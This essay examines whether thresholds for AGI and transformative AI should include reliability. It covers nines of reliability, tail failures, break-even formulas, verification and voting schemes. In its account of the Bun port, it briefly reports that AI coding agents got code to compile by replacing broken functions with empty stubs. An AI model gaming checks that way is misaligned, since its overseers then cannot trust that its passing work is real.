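# Should the Threshold for Transformative AI Require Reliability Against Rare Failures?

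## What do definitions of transformative AI say about reliability?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on the world are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A related idea, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Several companies name AGI as their goal, and forecasters predict when AGI and transformative AI will arrive. These forecasts need a threshold for judging whether either has arrived, and people have proposed many.

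Most of these thresholds concern what a system can do at its best or on average. Some critics want to add reliability as a condition, meaning that the system should consistently do what people want across repeated runs and changed conditions, and that the harm should stay bounded when it fails. Reliability matters most for AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps and take actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments. An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone sees it.

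Whether a threshold for transformative AI needs a reliability condition depends a good deal on whether it is defined by capabilities or by effects. LessWrong's glossary entry *Transformative AI* uses "AGI" to refer to specific capabilities and "transformative AI" to refer to effects on the world. Nearly all of the dispute about reliability concerns capabilities.

### Definitions by impact

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It describes AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't specify a success rate and doesn't need one, because it already requires whatever reliability the transition depends on. If agents fail so often or so badly that nobody will give them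 important work, the transition won't happen and they won't meet the definition. Error-prone systems can still meet it if extensive checking makes them reliable enough to bring the transition about.

The drawback of defining transformative AI by its impact is that the impact shows up late. Open Philanthropy has said that its forecasts refer to the time when an impact on this scale is more or less "locked in", which may come well before most of it has occurred. On this view, the effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810. But an observer in 1810 would have had to look at the machines and reason about what they could do, so applying the definition early still requires judging abilities.

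Ability tests also appear in the longer definition that Karnofsky offered because the short one leaves so much to judgment. It gives three alternatives. AI systems might be able to do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives the transition. They might be able to do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. Or an AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons might drive the transition directly. The alternatives about science and jobs are the ability tests, and both contain the word "unaided", which partly serves as a reliability condition. It is hard to call a system unaided if a person must check every output, and the checker's wages ought to count towards its cost. Karnofsky did not specify how many errors an unaided system may make. Surveys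 of AI experts have the same gap. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that these surveys define high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Some people also define AGI by its economic effects. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists two such proposals, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP. Customers who pay for a product have presumably found it dependable enough for their purposes, so high profits are some evidence of reliability. They are little evidence of generality, since, as *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out, the iPhone has also earned billions.

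### Definitions by ability

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" suggests systems that can work without supervision. "Outperform" is less clear, since a system can outperform people on average and still occasionally do something no competent employee would do.

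*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", gives the most careful account of what "outperform" means. It rates systems on performance (depth) and generality (breadth). Above the lowest level, performance is measured as a percentile of adults who have the relevant skill: "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level. A Competent AGI would therefore match or beat the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

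What a percentile threshold implies about reliability depends on how people and machines are ranked. If they are ranked by how rarely they make a serious mistake, the 50th percentile would be a severe test in trades where skilled people almost never make one. Ranking them by the quality of their typical work would reveal almost nothing about their worst performance. Morris and colleagues do not choose between these rankings, because they deliberately stop short of proposing a benchmark.

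"Levels of AGI" does consider failures in places. It denies the image generator DALL-E 2 an "Exceptional" rating partly because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. It also disagrees with people who think language models are already AGI, on the grounds that a model which is "not reliably correct" has not performed well enough. It expects that a general system will have to pass a very high percentage of tasks, but probably not 100%. It argues that after enough testing, any undiscovered failures will be "so specialized or atypical as to be practically irrelevant". A critic who worries about rare disasters would object to this step, because whether an atypical failure is irrelevant depends on how much harm it does, and the percentage of tasks passed doesn't measure harm.

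"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy on a separate six-level scale, from no AI at all to "AI as an Agent", a fully autonomous system that acts without continuous oversight and consults people when necessary. Greater ability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which level people should use, so developers might build an AGI and decide against letting it act alone. The paper also argues that a definition of AGI should concern potential and not deployment, because legal, social and safety obstacles can hold back a system that is technically able to do the work. Whether a system may make payments without approval is therefore a question about its level of autonomy, not about whether it is AGI. This separation is coherent, but it means that a forecast of when Competent AGI will arrive is not a forecast of when people can safely stop supervising it.

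Hendrycks and colleagues instead use a score. They define AGI as a system that equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they divide this standard into ten abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10%, and 100% is AGI. In October 2025, they scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%.

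Reliability counts for little in that total. The clearest test of it measures hallucination, the confident invention of facts. Without tools, a system must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The test is worth 4% of the score, and GPT-5 earned none of it. A system that failed only this test would score 96%. The authors warn that adding up marks "can obscure critical failures in bottleneck capabilities". Their example is a system that scores 90% but has no long-term memory, and so would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile of abilities next to the total, and add that the score does not directly predict automation.

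Forecasters, however, tend to use numbers roughly like these because they are available years before any economic transition. Another common proxy is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a fitted curve puts an agent's success rate at a stated level, often 50%. All such proxies are limited by the differences between the test and the job. David Rein of METR cautioned in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that even a brilliant result on the bar exam or medical boards does little to guarantee expert performance in messy, real conditions.

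The ability definitions also disagree with one another. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the performance-based family could confirm it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that the term "AGI" was no longer useful because the best systems met some people's definitions but fell well short of others'.

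### Definitions that mention reliability

Most definitions don't mention reliability. The best-known exception is from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who defines AGI as flexible, general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". In *No Virginia AGI is not imminent*, he calls this "subtly but importantly more ambitious" than beating most untrained people most of the time, and he warns against lowering the standard so far that the world fills with unreliable machines.

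"Comparable to human" is still a loose standard, and Marcus gives no failure rate. The online essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* points out that human ability varies enormously, so a standard that sounds ordinary can exclude nearly everybody. The essay is about talent, but dependability also varies, both between people and from week to week in the same person.

Marcus returned to the subject in 2026 with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to a *Nature* essay that argued that human-level AI had arrived. They hold that success on benchmarks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence, because reliability and resistance to systematic failure were part of the concept from early on. They name *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus also co-wrote, as a recent restatement of those requirements. That reading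 seems generous, since *A Definition of AGI* gives hallucination 4 marks in 100, although it does advise testers to rephrase questions and check that the answers hold up.

Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, proposes in its *Toward a Definition of AGI* that AGI arrives "when it makes economic sense to keep your agent running continuously". He thinks five things have to be in place first, including "trust and reliability", because people will not leave an agent on unless they feel confident that it "will not cause harm or make costly errors autonomously". He declines to set technical criteria for any of the five and lets users' choices decide. Those choices have the advantage of being observable, and they also make the threshold depend on the stakes. An agent that sorts a newsletter inbox all night could meet the threshold with an error rate that would be intolerable in an agent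 with access to the company's bank account.

The blogger Li, in *The AGI Question Nobody Is Asking Correctly*, compares Shipper's test with one from the investment firm Sequoia, which defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out". By Sequoia's standard, coding agents already qualified in January 2026. Li argues that Sequoia's standard measures whether an agent can do the work, while Shipper's measures whether anyone can leave it running. This seems right, and it explains how two informed observers can disagree about whether the same agent is AGI.

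Forecasting questions have to be more exact, because someone must eventually decide how they resolve. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is one such question on the forecasting site Metaculus, and a companion question covers a fully general system. At the end of October 2025, the site's estimates were October 2027 for the weakly general system and June 2033 for the fully general one.

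The companion question requires a single system to meet four conditions. It must "reliably pass" a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to identify it as a machine. It must answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a broad examination, and 90% on average. It must solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer. It must also assemble a model car from written instructions, for which a single demonstration is enough. The conditions rest on different statistics, with a minimum and an average for the examination, a first-attempt success rate for programming, and a best case for the model car.

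### Peak, average and tail

Peak capability is the hardest task a system can do at least sometimes, which is what the model car task tests. Average success is the share of attempts that succeed across a set of tasks. Reliability, as defined above, covers both consistency and limits on harm, so a single percentage can't measure it.

Two similarly named statistics show how far an agent's peak performance can differ from its consistency. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on 80% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so pass@5 is 99.97%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, so pass^5 is 33%. A developer could truthfully describe this agent as almost certain to solve the task within five attempts, or as likely to fail at least once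 in five attempts.

Which description fits depends on what happens to the failed attempts. If the user can check attempts easily and reliably, as when a computer verifies a mathematical proof, they can keep the good attempt and discard the rest, so pass@k is close to what matters. If every attempt takes effect immediately, as with payments, pass^k matters instead.

The independence assumption matters too. Suppose a different agent solves eight tasks out of ten every time and never solves the other two. Its average success rate is 80%, the same as the first agent's, but its pass@5 and pass^5 are also both 80%. This agent is much easier to use, since its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

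Engineers often count high success rates in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Li credits the AI researcher Sholto Douglas with the view that the usefulness of agents depends more on nines than on peak performance, and illustrates it with a job of ten steps that must all go right. With 90% success per step, the whole job succeeds only about 35% of the time, while with two nines per step it succeeds about 90% of the time, or one nine. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without its unit, such as a step, a task, a mile or an hour.

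The number of nines measures how often a system fails, but not how severe the failures are. A tail failure is both rare and severe, and because it is rare, it hardly changes an average score. Suppose two agents each fail on one task in 10,000, which is four nines of reliability. When the first fails, someone spends $100 redoing the work, so the expected loss is one cent per task. When the second fails, it wipes a customer database at a cost of $1 million, so the expected loss is $100 per task, possibly more than the task was worth. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, each agent has about a 95% chance of a perfect score.

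## Why might a threshold need a reliability condition?

Most benchmarks measure average performance, but in many jobs what matters is how often someone makes a disastrous mistake. In *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), Alyssa Vance used this difference to explain why self-driving cars kept missing their predicted dates while image and language models improved quickly. An image model can top a leaderboard with a good average, but a self-driving car has to match the worst-case performance of human drivers, which is very good.

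### How reliable are people?

Vance estimated drivers' reliability from the death rate on US roads, about one death per 100 million miles. She assumed 100 decisions per mile, which gives one fatal error in 10 billion decisions, or ten nines. (The percentage she printed has eleven nines, apparently by mistake.) The best models had about 99.9% accuracy on MNIST, an easy test of reading handwritten digits. Redwood Research, which was studying worst-case behaviour for AI safety, had reached about 99.997% with text generation models, or roughly one failure in 33,000. That is about 300,000 times her rate for drivers. MNIST couldn't have been used to measure reliability close to ten nines, because its test set has only 10,000 images, a few of them ambiguous.

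She made similar estimates for other work. Airlines flew about 40 million flights a year before the pandemic and had only a handful of fatal crashes, so if each flight gives the pilot 100 chances to crash, pilots make a fatal error in about one in a billion. Cosmetic surgery kills roughly one healthy patient in 300,000. With 200 chances to kill the patient in each operation, that is one fatal error in 60 million. Vance had also worked on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs. The language model could have produced sentences, but nobody was willing to let customers hear them unchecked, so the developers did not let it generate any text, and people approved every spoken line in advance.

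These are rough estimates, as she says, and the number of nines depends heavily on the unit. Jalopnik's *Human Drivers Avoid Crashes 99.999819% Of The Time* gives drivers nearly six nines, or about 1.8 crashes per million miles if the unit is a mile. Counting only deaths per mile gives eight nines. Splitting each mile into 100 decisions adds two more nines without making the drivers any safer.

Several commenters on Vance's post disputed its figure of 100 decisions per mile. ArthurB replied that drivers make very few life-or-death decisions, because they can correct most bad ones with another decision. Another commenter, avturchin, recalled reading that pilots make an error about every six minutes but have time to notice and fix it. If a driver faces one critical decision every 100 miles, the fatal error rate is one in a million critical decisions, which is six nines instead of ten. A machine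 could then make many small mistakes if it recovered from them as well as people do. Ivan Vendrov described the human skill as caution in unfamiliar situations, such as slowing down when something ahead looks strange. But the death rate per mile, which is what matters to a passenger, is the same however decisions are counted.

Other commenters attributed some of people's reliability to the systems around them. RedMan pointed to a century of work by road and vehicle engineers, and dsj to institutions that stop one person's error from becoming a catastrophe. Surgery used to be much deadlier, and better tools, procedures and training made it safer. JBlack answered that the source of the reliability doesn't matter, because if people are reliable only within a framework of knowledge and training that AI can't use, employers still shouldn't replace them with AI.

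A company can apply some of its existing checks, such as code review and spending limits, to an AI agent as easily as to an employee. However, as dadadarren observed in the same discussion, everyday jobs have evolved around the mistakes that people make. For example, a limit on single payments protects against a clerk who types an extra zero, but does little against an agent that makes the same small wrong payment 5,000 times overnight.

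Bucky argued that driving and aviation don't show that people are reliable in general, since these tasks were selected for being ones people can do reliably. If people had been hopeless at driving, there would be no fast roads full of drivers, or the rules would be much more forgiving. The objection is weaker against a threshold that concerns existing jobs, because those jobs survived the selection. It leaves open the possibility that AI could transform the economy through new kinds of work, which people would design around AI's weaknesses.

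ArthurB and Douglas_Knight also disagreed about which people to compare AI with. ArthurB wanted the standard to be a rested and attentive driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting. Douglas_Knight replied that the machine should be compared with the average driver it would replace, which for a robotaxi is a taxi driver, who probably isn't drunk. Douglas_Knight's comparison seems right for estimating how many lives a machine would save, though the public may well demand a higher standard.

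### From unreliable to untrusted

AI that is much less reliable than people could still transform the economy, unless its unreliability keeps it out of important work. A commenter on *Why I take short timelines seriously*, which NicholasKees posted on LessWrong in January 2024, claimed that it does. When someone suggested that an AI which fails 1% of the time would simply be "both high skill and unreliable", the commenter objected that nobody would call a car skilled if it drove well 99% of the time and crashed fatally the other 1%, because reliability is part of driving skill.

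The commenter then imagined an AI software engineer that was great 99% of the time but had "totally weird inexplicable failure modes" the other 1%. Supervising it would be stressful, and the company would have to keep limiting the damage it could do. The commenter concluded that such AIs "won't be given control of lots of things, and therefore won't be transformative" until they become reliable enough.

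The word "inexplicable" matters as much as the 1%. Many human engineers make a serious mistake in one task out of a hundred, but their managers have some idea which tasks those will be and assign extra reviewers to them. If failures could occur in any task, the manager has to check every task or accept the risk on all of them.

The argument assumes that AI needs control to be transformative, and that people decide whether it gets control. Both assumptions are open to challenge. AI could have large effects through work that people check, and another commenter replied that the real question is when AI "can employ itself". The argument is strongest for agents deployed without a person checking their actions before they take effect.

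### The march of nines

If trust requires several more nines of reliability, a forecaster needs to know how long each one takes. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gave an influential answer in Patel's October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He described a "march of nines" in which every nine takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. His team at Tesla got through perhaps two or three in about five years, and he thought more remained. He also recalled an apparently perfect ride in a Waymo car in about 2014 that made him think the technology was very close.

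If each additional nine of reliability takes equal work, that would explain why demonstrations and benchmarks mislead people. Going from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points to a score, but going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 points, and going from there to 99.99% adds 0.09. The chart of scores would flatten near the top while most of the work remained. At the pace Karpathy recalls, roughly two years per nine, an agent with a 90% success rate would need about six years to reach 99.99%.

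A nine doesn't have to take two years, and the work can vary from one nine to the next. Karpathy was generalising from one project and wasn't sure how many nines it had achieved. A larger team or better tools could shorten the time. But each nine makes the remaining failures ten times rarer, so engineers need ten times as many trials to find the same number of failures to fix. Assuming constant work per nine may therefore be optimistic for a product that doesn't yet have many users.

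Patel and Karpathy also disagreed about how well the comparison with cars applies to other work. Patel suggested that self-driving took so long largely because engineers had to solve perception and common sense, which large language models already provide. Moving a model into a new profession might then resemble moving a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy doubted that language models provide so much, since they are still fallible and have many gaps. If Patel is right, developers have to achieve most of the nines only once, but if every profession has its own odd failures, they may have to repeat much of that work in each.

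Karpathy accepted that software is far easier to change and copy than anything physical, so adoption could be much faster. But he denied that mistakes in software generally do little harm, because a security flaw can leak the personal data of millions of people. Patel said human drivers have about one accident per 400,000 miles, or one every seven years, and that a coding agent would reach the equivalent of seven years much sooner because it never stops writing. Copying also raises the number of failures. If 1,000 copies of an agent each did 100 tasks a day with 99.999% reliability per task, about one task would fail every day.

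Agents can still be useful before they meet a reliability condition. In a blog post named after the interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) agreed that agents which could replace an employee were not coming in 2025, but added that very good coding agents had already arrived. Programmers can run the code these agents write and see whether it works, so many of the failures do little harm.

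### Why long tasks need more nines

In the earlier example, a job of ten steps succeeded only about 35% of the time when each step succeeded 90% of the time. In general, if n steps must all go right, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the job succeeds with probability pⁿ. When failures are rare, the job's failure rate is roughly n times the failure rate per step. A job ten times longer therefore fails about ten times as often, which lowers its reliability by about one nine (for example, from 99.9% to 99%). An agent that must complete a 100-step job 99% of the time must succeed at each step about 99.99% of the time.

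The formula exaggerates the problem when the steps don't depend on one another. If an agent translates ten separate letters and spoils one, the other nine are still good. Errors also stop compounding if the agent notices and fixes them. If it gets 10% of steps wrong but fixes nine out of ten of those errors before going on, its reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, and a ten-step job succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 35%.

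AI agents are not yet very good at catching and correcting their own mistakes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a small early mistake, such as a missing filter in a database query, can stay in an agent's working material. The agent treats it as correct in later steps, so the final result can be consistent but completely wrong. When problems appear, the agent tends to fix them locally instead of going back to check its assumptions. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that agents tested on a benchmark called ReflecTool-Bench were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising errors from outside.

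It isn't clear that greater ability alone will fix this. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, reports a 2025 comparison of three models in which the weakest corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest only 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder for them to find by rechecking. The strongest model gained less from correcting itself but was still much more reliable. It was right 94% of the time at first, against 66% for the weakest, so after correction about 5% of its answers would still be wrong, against 25% of the weakest model's (ignoring any right answers that the models spoiled).

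Engineers can also build recovery into the software around an agent. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records checkpoints of both the agent's context and its environment, so the agent can return to an earlier checkpoint and try again with information from the failed attempt. This works when the software controls the environment. A checkpoint can restore a deleted file, but it can't unsend an email or recover a payment from a stranger.

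### When does unchecked work pay?

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how much damage its failures do. In the same LessWrong discussion as the 99% engineer, someone described a robot that assembles gears for other robots. If it wrecks itself and the equipment around it 1% of the time, it may destroy more than it produces, which would make it too unreliable to use. But if it still makes a profit despite some dramatic failures, its owners should run it.

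A simple formula makes this exact. Let p be the probability that the agent succeeds at a task, V the value of a success, L the average loss from a failure, and c the cost of running the agent. Unchecked work pays, on average, if

pV − (1 − p)L > c

The first term is the expected benefit and the second is the expected damage. Solving for p gives

p > (L + c) / (V + L)

Suppose that a successful task is worth $100 and costs $5 to run. The required success rate then depends only on the loss.

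| Average loss from a failure | Success rate needed | Failures the owner can afford |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | 95 in 100 |
| $100 | 52.5% | 47 in 100 |
| $10,000 | 99.06% | 1 in 106 |
| $1,000,000 | 99.99% | 1 in about 10,500 |

When the loss from a failure is much larger than the value of the task, each tenfold increase in the loss requires about one more nine in the success rate, such as 99.9% instead of 99%. An agent with a 99% success rate breaks even at a loss of $9,400, or 94 times the value of the task. The 99% engineer would therefore be worth using only when a failure would lose less than that. Longer tasks require a higher success rate at each step. If the task with a $10,000 loss has ten steps that must all go right, each step needs a success rate of about 99.9%.

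L is an average over all failures, and a few disasters can account for most of it. An average of $10,000 could mean that every failure costs $10,000, or that 99 failures out of 100 cost nothing and the other costs $1 million. An owner who had seen only 50 failures might easily have missed the expensive kind and concluded that L was close to zero. Even an owner who knows L exactly may want more than the break-even rate, since a small company could go bankrupt before its losses average out. The formula also leaves out harm to other people unless someone makes the owner pay for it.

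An agent that satisfies the formula could still be worse than hiring a person. Suppose a person does the $100 task for $50 and succeeds 99.9% of the time, with a loss of $10,000 on each failure. The employer gains $39.90 per task on average. The agent costs $5, so the employer gains more by using it if its success rate is above about 99.45%. At that rate, it fails more than five times as often as the person. Employers therefore don't always need the human-level reliability that Vance had in mind, only enough for the savings to cover the extra damage. That can mean anything from a success rate below 90% to one with many nines, such as 99.999%.

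Owners can also reduce L instead of raising p. One person in the LessWrong discussion proposed using robots behind locked doors, in mines, warehouses and closed shops, where a failure would damage goods rather than injure people. Growing dependence on AI raises L. *AI demands unprecedented reliability*, an online post, argues that society will rely on AI more than on any earlier technology, and so should demand more reliability than any earlier technology has achieved. Its examples of things that failed suddenly after people had come to depend on them include the Irish potato crop and Dutch dams. The post is right to stress dependence, since a flaw in a model that thousands of companies use could hurt all of them at once. But it gives no failure rate and treats even a perfect track record as insufficient, so it would be hard to turn into a threshold that any system could be shown to meet.

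### Do weak productivity gains support the argument?

If unreliability keeps AI out of important work, its effect on productivity should be small so far, which is what economists have found. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimated in November that data centre construction had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come from spending, which a data centre adds to however well its AI agents perform. Furman believes that AI has also begun to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge the effect on overall productivity to be small so far. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI.

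Slow adoption would produce the same figures even if AI agents were perfectly reliable. Carollo and colleagues also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, although adoption is growing rapidly. Furman divided firms into three groups in an interview with the Chinese outlet Yicai (Feng 冯, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, 2026). He said that most have not adopted AI on a large scale. Some are less productive for now because they are paying people to work out how to use it, and perhaps 10% have worked it out and are seeing large gains. He expects the other firms to follow, and thinks productivity would rise even if the models never improved again.

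The large gains at some firms are evidence against the claim that AI is too unreliable to be worth much. But AI may still be too unreliable to work unsupervised, since those firms may be checking its output or using it where mistakes do little harm. Unreliability and slow adoption can also both explain small national productivity gains, because a company may be slow to adopt agents precisely because it doesn't trust them. Small national gains are therefore weak evidence for a reliability condition. A more informative test would compare tasks that agents do equally well but where mistakes do very different amounts of harm. If reliability is the obstacle, firms should hand over the tasks with less harmful mistakes much sooner, but if the obstacle is mostly unfamiliarity, the potential harm should make little difference.

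## Why might reliability be the wrong test?

In October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an AI model that had produced no results for more than 90% of the problems it tried. Yet Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, called the day of the release perhaps the biggest in the history of mathematics. A threshold that required reliability would have excluded this model.

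### When checking is cheap

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372, a success rate of 9.3%. It counted 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost the same, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, less than a few months of a mathematician's salary. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

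Failed attempts at a proof do little harm if a computer can detect them. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step against the rules of logic. A proof that passes is correct however unreliable its author was. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, and one person reading 1,000 lines an hour would need more than eight working years to finish it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and that a checker written independently of Lean's own accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

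The kernel can't check whether a theorem is the one mathematicians had in mind, so people still have to check the statement, though not the proof. Experts had already vetted a statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. A day after the proof's release, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib certified it in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), partly because two separate tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly.

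AI is also making it easier to put proofs into a form that computers can check. In September, the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that mathematicians no longer need to write Lean code, because AI can generate it. A week earlier, Anthropic had formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and "hardly caused a stir".

Programmers rely on tests more than proofs, but tests can also make unreliable agents useful. Bun is a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time did this in 11 days, for around $165,000, while he monitored them. He thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. (Anthropic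 owns Bun and employs Sumner.)

The copies made plenty of mistakes. Some ran commands that interfered with one another's work, and some got code to compile by replacing broken functions with empty stubs. At one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner used several layers of checks. At least two other copies looked for errors in each writer's changes, without seeing the writer's reasoning. The code then had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks and worked on the new version too because they were written in a third language, TypeScript. People later found 19 things that the port had broken, and the team fixed them all. Willison (2026) inspected his installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found convincing signs that it already ran on the Rust version.

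The break-even formula from the last section shows how much difference a check can make. Suppose that a check costs r per task and catches a share q of the failures, and that the owner can discard those failures without further loss. Using the agent then pays, on average, if

pV − (1 − p)(1 − q)L > c + r

which means that the success rate must satisfy

p > ((1 − q)L + c + r) / (V + (1 − q)L)

In the earlier example, a successful task is worth $100 and costs $5 to run, and the average failure loses $10,000. A check that catches 99% of failures cuts that average loss to $100. If the check costs $10, the required success rate falls from 99.06% to 57.5%.

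| Check | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | 99.06% |
| Costs $10, catches 99% of failures | 57.5% |
| Costs $10, catches 90% of failures | 92.3% |
| Costs $50, catches 99% of failures | 77.5% |
| Costs $90, catches 99% of failures | 97.5% |

When checking is this easy, users may even prefer an inconsistent agent. If an agent always makes the same attempt, a second try adds nothing. An agent with an independent 10% chance on each try will solve the problem within 40 tries about 98.5% of the time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, who measure how dependable agents are, accept in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that consistency would be a fault in a brainstorming tool.

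But a lot of work is expensive to check. A manager may have to redo an agent's market analysis to find out whether it is right, and it may take years to learn whether a contract was well drafted. In the example above, a check would not be worth buying if it cost $95 or more. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of verifying its output. Even in mathematics, OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for only about 300 of its 719 manuscripts. *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), Signal Desk's summary of reporting by The Verge, points out that the burden of checking falls on other people.

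The formula also assumes that the check catches harmful failures as reliably as harmless ones, but checks can have blind spots. Most of the faults in the Bun port came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, Rust left a line out of the finished program because it was inside a debugging check, while Zig had always run it. These faults were easy to repair, but a similar blind spot in a system that made payments could be expensive.

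A reliability condition therefore shouldn't apply to work that is easy to check. The condition would be unnecessary everywhere only if AI could transform the economy through such work alone. That is plausible, since one of Karnofsky's routes to transformative AI is scientific research, which depends heavily on mathematics and software. However, a new drug or reactor also has to pass physical tests, which remain slow and costly even if AI makes the design almost free.

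### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Unreliable systems can also check one another. In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a dependable computer from undependable parts by running several copies of each part and using the majority output. This works even if the parts that determine the majority sometimes fail, provided that failures are rare enough and independent.

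The gain from voting can be very large. Suppose that n copies of a model answer a question independently, and each is right with probability p, which is more than one half. The chance that the majority is wrong is at most

e^(−2n(p − ½)²)

so it falls exponentially as the number of votes rises. If each copy is right 90% of the time, a majority of five is wrong about 0.9% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 0.03%. The formula guarantees another nine for every seven or so votes added. Training a bigger model is a much more expensive way to reduce errors, because the error rate tends to fall only as a power of the computing used. If it fell with the square root, for example, each nine would take 100 times as much computing as the one before.

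*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Language models working alone can usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but almost always fail with more.

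Meyerson and colleagues made each call to a model responsible for a single move. The model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and it returned the next move and the resulting position. The system kept asking for answers until one of them led every other by m votes. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

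1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m)

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong. Without voting, a model has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. With a required lead of two votes, about one move in a million goes wrong, so the full solution succeeds about 35% of the time. With a lead of three, about one move in a billion goes wrong, and the success rate rises to 99.9%. A lead of four would be enough for a puzzle a thousand times longer. Meyerson and colleagues set the lead at three and used a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini, which completed the puzzle without an error.

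The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Each call included a strategy known to work, the right move was always clear, and no disk moved until the vote was over. An agent that negotiates with a supplier has none of these advantages. Meyerson and colleagues say their experiment tested how well models carry out a plan, not how well they devise one, and they leave open which important problems people can split into such small steps.

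Voting also depends on the voters making different mistakes. If a model always gets the same 10% of questions wrong, a majority vote among a thousand copies would still be right only 90% of the time. A few such questions are enough to make a long task fail. If the model usually prefers the same wrong answer on one step in 10,000, a million-step task contains about 100 of those steps, and adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win on each of them.

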